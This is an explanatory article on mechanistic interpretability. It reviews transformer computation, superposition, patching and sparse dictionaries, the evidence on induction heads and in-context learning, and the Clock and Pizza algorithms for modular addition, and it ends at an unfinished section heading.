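# Limits of Mechanistic Interpretability: From Circuits in Small Networks to Partial Accounts of Frontier Models

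## What would it take to explain how a language model produces its output?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network by finding the algorithm its weights carry out. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the method the trained model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to trying to recover readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

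Researchers can read every weight in a language model, record every intermediate value, change any of them and repeat the run exactly. But knowing each part this precisely does not amount to understanding the system, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem that an information-processing system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) apply his scheme to language models in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The machinery is familiar (matrix multiplications on ordinary chips), and the problem looks simple, since training mostly rewards correct prediction of the next piece of text, but nobody can read the procedure directly from the weights and intermediate values.

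Testing the model from outside will not explain how it produces its output either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two networks can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sound general method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Telling them apart requires looking at the computation.

### From a token to a prediction

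Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and assigns each fragment an identifying number. An embedding table learned in training then converts each number into a vector, a list of hundreds of values in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

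This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For example, the vector for "bat" might at first represent both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment after attention brings in information from the word "baseball" earlier in the text. The second part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

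Write x₀ for the embedding and x₁ for the stream after one layer. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the arithmetic is

x₁ = x₀ + Attn₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀ + Attn₁(x₀))

and every later layer repeats the pattern. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A softmax function turns them into probabilities, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

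Because the final residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention layer and each MLP layer. Researchers can calculate these contributions exactly for a given prompt once the rescaling factor is fixed. The contributions alone do not explain the output, because what a late layer contributes depends on what earlier layers wrote to the stream, and the calculation does not show why they wrote it.

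Elhage and colleagues begin with the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger transformers keep this direct path and add the output of their layers to it.

### The two halves of an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The head then averages the value vectors, weighted by these shares, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

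An attention head uses four matrices, which act only in pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues could multiply each pair with the embedding and unembedding matrices to get two very large tables that relate tokens directly to tokens.

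For the phrase "keep … in mind", the QK table has a large entry for "in" attending to "keep", and the OV table has a large entry for "keep" raising the logit of "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", then "at" attends to "keep" as well, and "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit acts only on the attended token, regardless of which token attends to it, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their trained models. The two tables show exactly how these seemingly senseless errors arise.

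The split also lets researchers record an attention-only model's attention shares on a prompt and hold them fixed. With the shares fixed, the model is a linear function of its input tokens, which makes it easy to break into parts. Later methods for much larger models use the same technique.

### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a pattern of activity that represents one property of the input or of the upcoming output. Researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of possible activity vectors. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction.

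Some neurons represent a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons less convenient units for explaining a model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single-feature neuron that is highly active at the word "blue" and almost nowhere else, and that shifts the output towards blue things when an experimenter turns it up. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions polysemantic neurons in vision models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

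One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were active most of the time, but it represented more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles, when each was rarely active.

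Superposition works well only if features are rarely active together. For example, five features can be represented in a plane by directions of length one that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU with a small negative offset removes all four false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at that strength, the reading is about 0.62 for the inactive feature between them and only 0.19 for each active one, so the output is wrong. It is still a hypothesis that large language models use superposition, and polysemantic neurons can arise for other reasons.

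A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The one-layer models of 2021 contain a small one, made up of a token, an attention head and a logit. Their tokenizer stores "Ralph" as a single token when a space precedes it, but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads partly specialise in handling this split. At "R", the QK circuit directs attention back to an earlier unsplit "Ralph", and the OV circuit raises the logit of "alph".

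### Tools for testing an explanation

Researchers need a way to test whether a part of the model affects its output. The simplest is ablation, in which they set a neuron, an attention head or a feature to zero (or to its average value) and see how the output changes.

Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another, is more selective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one attention head's activity from the Italy run into the France run moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that head carried information about the country. The experiment cannot detect information that the two runs share, such as that the answer should be a city.

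What activation patching shows also depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes patching clean activity into a corrupted run, which shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from patching corrupted activity into a clean run, which shows what is necessary to maintain it. The results can differ. For example, if either of two attention heads can supply "Paris" alone, disabling one doesn't change the output, even though both belong in the explanation.

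Ablation and patching test parts that researchers have already chosen. If superposition is roughly right, neurons are poor choices, so researchers use sparse dictionaries to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary. It is a small separate network that takes the activity at one place in the model, represents it with a much larger set of units, and reconstructs the original activity from them. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the units, so that only a few units are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit then matches one feature.

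A transcoder has the same design but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it stands in for a step of computation rather than describing one state. A cross-layer transcoder lets each unit write to later layers as well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of the open Qwen-3 models, uses transcoders with 163,840 units each and labels units based on the text that activates them most.

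Dictionaries of both kinds are approximations, and the loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced some of the model's activity with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million units. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People who say they understand part of a model may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

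The most modest kind of explanation identifies what a part of the model represents. Reading the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is a start, but it can be misleading. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case where annotators gave the same direction in BERT, an early Google language model, very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter test with three conditions. One must be able to predict the property from the activity, removing that information must make the model worse at its task, and it must be possible to induce a mistake. For example, inserting the "blue" activity while the model processes a sentence about a red car should make it treat the car as blue. A label that meets all three conditions is a good one, but it doesn't explain how the model computed the feature.

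A trace explains how a model produced one token on one prompt. For "the capital of France is", it would identify the parts of the model that carried information about "France" and "capital" to the last position and show how they raised the logit of "Paris". The trace succeeds if those parts account for most of that logit, the researcher states how much they leave unexplained, and changing one part alters the later ones as the trace predicts. The same trace may not hold for a prompt about Italy, and a paragraph-long answer would need a separate trace for each of its hundreds of tokens. Barez and colleagues consider the step from single tokens to behaviour that unfolds over many tokens an unsolved problem.

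Explaining a behaviour starts with specifying the inputs it covers, such as every prompt that asks for the capital of a country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an explanation relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, and requires it to predict new examples and survive interventions. The usual measure is how much of the model's performance a proposed circuit recovers when it runs without the rest of the network. This measures behavioural faithfulness, or agreement in outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the circuit's steps to match those the model uses. A lookup table and a carrying procedure can both return correct sums, so a score based on the sums alone cannot show which one the network uses. A circuit can also be real but incomplete, because other routes through the network may contribute to the same behaviour.

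The most demanding kind of explanation is an end-to-end account of the whole network, which runs from input to output, leaves no step unexplained, and could replace the network on the stated range of inputs. Researchers can test such an explanation by making the replacement. Sharkey and colleagues describe a project in which researchers checked their explanation of a curve detector in a vision network by swapping the detector's parts for simple handmade ones, though this covered only one component of the network.

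An explanation must also be much shorter than the network and in terms a person can follow, because a copy of the weights would pass the replacement test perfectly and explain nothing. Elhage and colleagues concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained in the one-layer attention-only model, in the sense that one can understand a giant linear regression. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table in that model has some 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. Any shorter description will drop some of those entries, so a claim to have explained a network needs to state how much error it tolerates and which inputs it covers.

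Most published work attempts less than this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that the field's main objective is to reverse-engineer an entire network and that current research addresses fragments of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow, well-defined behaviours.

Researchers have come close to explaining, from end to end, how very small networks carry out a few algorithms. They have also traced parts of the computation behind single outputs of the language models that companies offer to the public, but much of what happens in these models between prompt and answer remains unexplained.

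## How well are induction heads understood?

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the head raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found these heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and used the weights to work out how the heads operate.

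### The algorithm

The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position, its QK circuit directs attention to the position just before, and its OV circuit copies the token there into the residual stream. After this layer, the residual stream at "Sally" encodes both the current token, "Sally", and the previous one, "Aunt".

The induction head sits in the second layer. At the second "Aunt", its query represents the current token, "Aunt". Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Sally" also represents "Aunt". Because the query and key match, the QK circuit directs attention to "Sally". The OV circuit then copies that token, which raises the logit of "Sally". If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

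One layer is not enough, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them has written to it. The key at "Sally" would then hold no trace of "Aunt". Write tᵢ for the token at position i. Position aside, a head in a one-layer model decides how much position i attends to position j from tᵢ and tⱼ alone. A previous-token head in the layer below adds a term of the form

M(tᵢ, tⱼ₋₁)

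which compares the current token with the one just before position j. If M is large whenever its two tokens are the same, attention goes to whatever followed earlier copies of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's key.

A one-layer model can also copy, but more crudely. It might learn that "Aunt" should attend to common first names, and so predict "Sally". It would make the same prediction if the earlier text had said "Cousin Sally", and it would fail on a name that rarely follows "Aunt" in the training data. An induction head doesn't depend on such statistics. Elhage and colleagues showed this by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places.

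The weights provide further evidence. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. For the induction heads, both the matching matrix in the QK circuit and the copying matrix in the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the algorithm requires.

### How well the account fits a two-layer model

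The first description of induction heads was a little too simple. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a stricter test on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing takes every path through the network that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and feeds it activity from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well. The researchers tested the model's predictions after tokens where induction is often helpful. Feeding the two induction heads entirely from unrelated text raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213. Restoring only the paths in the standard account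 recovered just 35% of that difference.

Tested separately, the claim that the head copies the attended token directly from its embedding recovered 90%, and the claim that its keys come from the previous-token head recovered 79%. The claim that its queries come directly from the current token's embedding recovered only 51%. In this model, three other first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. This changes how the stream represents that token, and the induction heads' queries use the changed version. Queries and keys also draw on the last three positions, which would let the heads match longer phrases. With these additions, the account recovered 86%. A looser hypothesis reached 91% but specified less about what the first-layer heads do.

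The components in the standard account are real and in the right order, but the account is far from explaining even a model with sixteen attention heads from input to output.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether the same heads matter in much larger models. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not read the algorithm from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and raise the attended token's logit.

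A head can meet this definition without using the mechanism described above. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different one. An earlier head finds the previous "Aunt" and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one to reach "Sally".

Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a bigger drop between the 50th and 500th tokens means the model gains more from the extra context.

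In every model with more than one layer, this drop grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A drop of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token was about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. Predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

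Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

kⱼ ← a·kⱼ + (1 − a)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets a, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This gives a single layer the shifted key that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change went through the abrupt improvement, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is good evidence that shifted keys matter, though it does not show that larger models use nothing else.

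The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded the evidence accordingly:

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only, up to 6 layers | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
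| With MLP layers, up to 6 layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only about 15 snapshots from each full-scale model's training run, so it is weaker evidence that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. The paper also raises a plausible alternative, that the abrupt change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. In that case, other mechanisms could appear alongside induction heads and produce much of the in-context learning.

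### Do the heads exist and copy?

Later work supports the narrower claim that language models contain heads that match and copy patterns. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found a strong induction head in each. The highest prefix-matching scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top head damaged copying, but so did removing the MLP layer beside it, and in the smallest model removing the MLP layer did more damage. Attention heads alone therefore do not fully explain copying in these models.

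*What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives causal evidence for the link between previous-token heads and induction heads. In a small language model, removing both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The queries again came through other first-layer components, here an MLP layer and a head that attends to the current position. This fits the scrubbing result, in which the query was the weakest part of the standard account.

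### Do they explain in-context learning?

The broader claim has held up less well, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant that a model's predictions improve as a text gets longer. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.

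Olsson and colleagues found some evidence that induction heads can do more than copy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier examples in a made-up classification task. But these were a few selected heads, and nobody had shown how much the model's few-shot performance depended on them.

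After the abrupt change, the score was about 0.4 whether a model had two layers or 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. A measure that gives such different models about the same score is unlikely to capture the ability to learn new tasks from examples.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the task is no longer clear, then replace a single head's output with its average from intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task.

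Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, so ablating "induction heads" can also remove function-vector heads, which encode the task.

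They therefore repeated the ablations while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had a similar effect. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with size. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because they measured different things.

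Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt studied the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training snapshots. They saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with no training signal from tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same context. These made up about 32% of all tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below that of a normally trained model. In a shorter control run, skipping the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

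The altered model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers also ensured that no example had the same answer as the test question, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both models learned to do this at about the same time, though the altered one never went through the abrupt change. Some weaker induction heads did form, so the experiment does not prove that a model can do without them entirely, but it casts serious doubt on the claim that few-shot learning depends on their sudden appearance.

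Recent evidence is mixed. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM, a model of both speech and text, substantially reduced in-context learning. Some of the drop may have occurred because some of these heads also encode the task, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt controlled for in their study.

The role of induction heads also depends on how a model acquires its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models in the three-billion-parameter class: an ordinary transformer, one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, while improvement over a long text depended more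 on induction heads. But removing larger numbers of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had four layers.

For attention-only models of a few layers, researchers know the main algorithm and have causal evidence that it produces most of the benefit of longer context. In ordinary transformers of one to seven billion parameters, induction heads help to predict repeated text, but the best evidence is that they are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning. None of these experiments tested a current frontier model, and newer methods for production models do not settle the question either. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace influences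 on a single prompt. These graphs hold attention fixed, so they cannot show why a model attends to "Sally" when it reaches the second "Aunt".

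## How completely has modular addition in a small network been explained?

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition and worked out how it computes the answer. Unlike the account of induction heads, theirs covers the MLP neurons as well as the attention heads.

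The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 226,000 weights. It takes three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% (about 3,830) of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and went through that set 40,000 times.

The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes but still did badly on pairs it had not seen. Around the 10,000th pass, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a network generalises long after memorising its training data.

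### The algorithm

The trained network places each number on several circles. Each circle has a frequency k, which is a whole number. If w = 2πk/113, the embedding turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on that circle. Increasing a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a full turn.

The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

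cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. Wrapping around at 113 needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number moves its point around the circle k full times, back to where it started.

Finally, the output weights compare this point with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

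For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this step is a weighted sum, which a matrix can compute. The logit of c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few key frequencies k, which in this network are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For 70 + 60, the answer 17 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is exactly 1. Other answers score less:

| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
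|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The column for 25 shows why one frequency is not enough. At frequency 14 alone, 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The closest competitors over all five frequencies are 1 and 33, at about 2.6 each, so 17 wins comfortably. (The table weights the frequencies equally. In the trained network, the strongest counts about 1.6 times as much as the weakest.)

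### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 frequencies, and a list with no pattern would need nearly all of them. The embedding matrix had significant components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the map from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of its size.

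As predicted, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activity along each of those ten directions. The sum of five cosines, with fitted weights, explained 95% of the variation in the logits across all inputs and answers.

Some of the multiplication happens in the attention layer. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b in shares that vary periodically with a and b. A head multiplies these shares by what it copies from each position, so it can produce products of sines and cosines. Two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency, while the other two together make the embeddings larger. The neurons do the rest of the multiplication. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

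These fits could still be coincidental, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. The original network's average loss on unseen pairs was 0.00000024, so it assigned almost all of the probability to the right answer. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised it considerably. Blocking the ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

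Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, which strongly supports the claim that the network's correct answers come from those frequencies. But it also means that the simplified network differs slightly from the real one, which also computes the 5% of logit variation outside the formula.

The algorithm recurred in other training runs. Four more networks with the same design used three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between runs. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that generalised and was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The fit was looser in some of them. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variation in the logits.

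### What happens during grokking

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

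For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its loss on both training and unseen pairs barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was already shifting gradually from memory to the trigonometric method. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

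The networks grokked only with weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation, and only when training data was scarce. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, they generalised straight away. Similarly, a two-layer attention-only transformer trained to continue repeated sequences formed induction heads abruptly even with unlimited data, but grokked only when Nanda and colleagues limited it to 512 examples.

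Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours whichever performs the task with smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In "semi-grokking", late generalisation is only partial.

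The two loss measures are seriously limited, because researchers had to know the finished algorithm to define them and neither predicts when the jump will come.

### Clock and Pizza

Networks do not always learn the trigonometric method for this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. Some used the trigonometric method, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

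A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the dial, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so that line represents the answer 4. Every answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

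In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The bracket contains half the angle that the network needs, and the factor in front can be negative, which flips the midpoint to the other side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the angle and ignores the flip. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, while the Clock requires them or the attention heads to multiply. The logit of c at one frequency is then

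|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. If a Pizza network had the same modulus and five frequencies as the network in the example, the answer 17 would total 5 for 65 + 65 but only about 3 for 70 + 60. A Clock network would give it 5 both times.

When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the method fails. On the dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 5 and 11, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 4. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by restricting a Pizza network to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs with particular differences. With three circles, which have different opposite pairs, its accuracy reached 91.4%. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in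 the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

The architecture influences which method a network learns. The Pizza network used constant attention, so its heads weighted a and b equally regardless of their values. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention, and found that the dominant method shifted from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share for the Clock to dominate.

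Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used. So a detailed account of one network does not show how other networks perform modular addition, even if they also get every answer right.

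*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a more general method. The method resembles an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In one Pizza network with modulus 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers spaced about four apart (59/15). Its activity narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set, and groups of neurons with other frequencies narrow it further. Neurons in a Clock network show the same pattern. This description covers more networks, but it omits the steps that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, and those steps determine which inputs a network handles poorly.

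### How the neurons double an angle

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs and fitted formulas to its neurons, but they did not explain how hundreds of ReLU neurons together produce the right trigonometric function. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for Pizza networks with modulus 59 and constant attention.

They found that almost every neuron has one main frequency, w, and an angle φ, called its phase. The neuron is active when cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) is positive. It then adds to the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). In the main network, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

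Within each frequency, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. No single neuron doubles the angle, but the sum does. When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the neurons' sum differed from the exact area by only 3% to 5% on average.

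They also explained why the Clock formula fits the main Pizza network's logits better than the Pizza formula does (98% of the variation against 86%), even though constant attention rules out the Clock's way of multiplying. Someone who looked only at these logits would have picked the wrong algorithm. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This second response adds most to the right answer when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza signal disappears. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they played little part in the final predictions.

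Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. The area estimate was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the 358 key frequencies in those 100 networks.

These results do not carry over directly to the network with modulus 113. In that network, attention varies with the input and does part of the multiplication. Researchers have good approximations of what its neurons compute, but not an equally detailed derivation.

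### Measuring completeness with proofs

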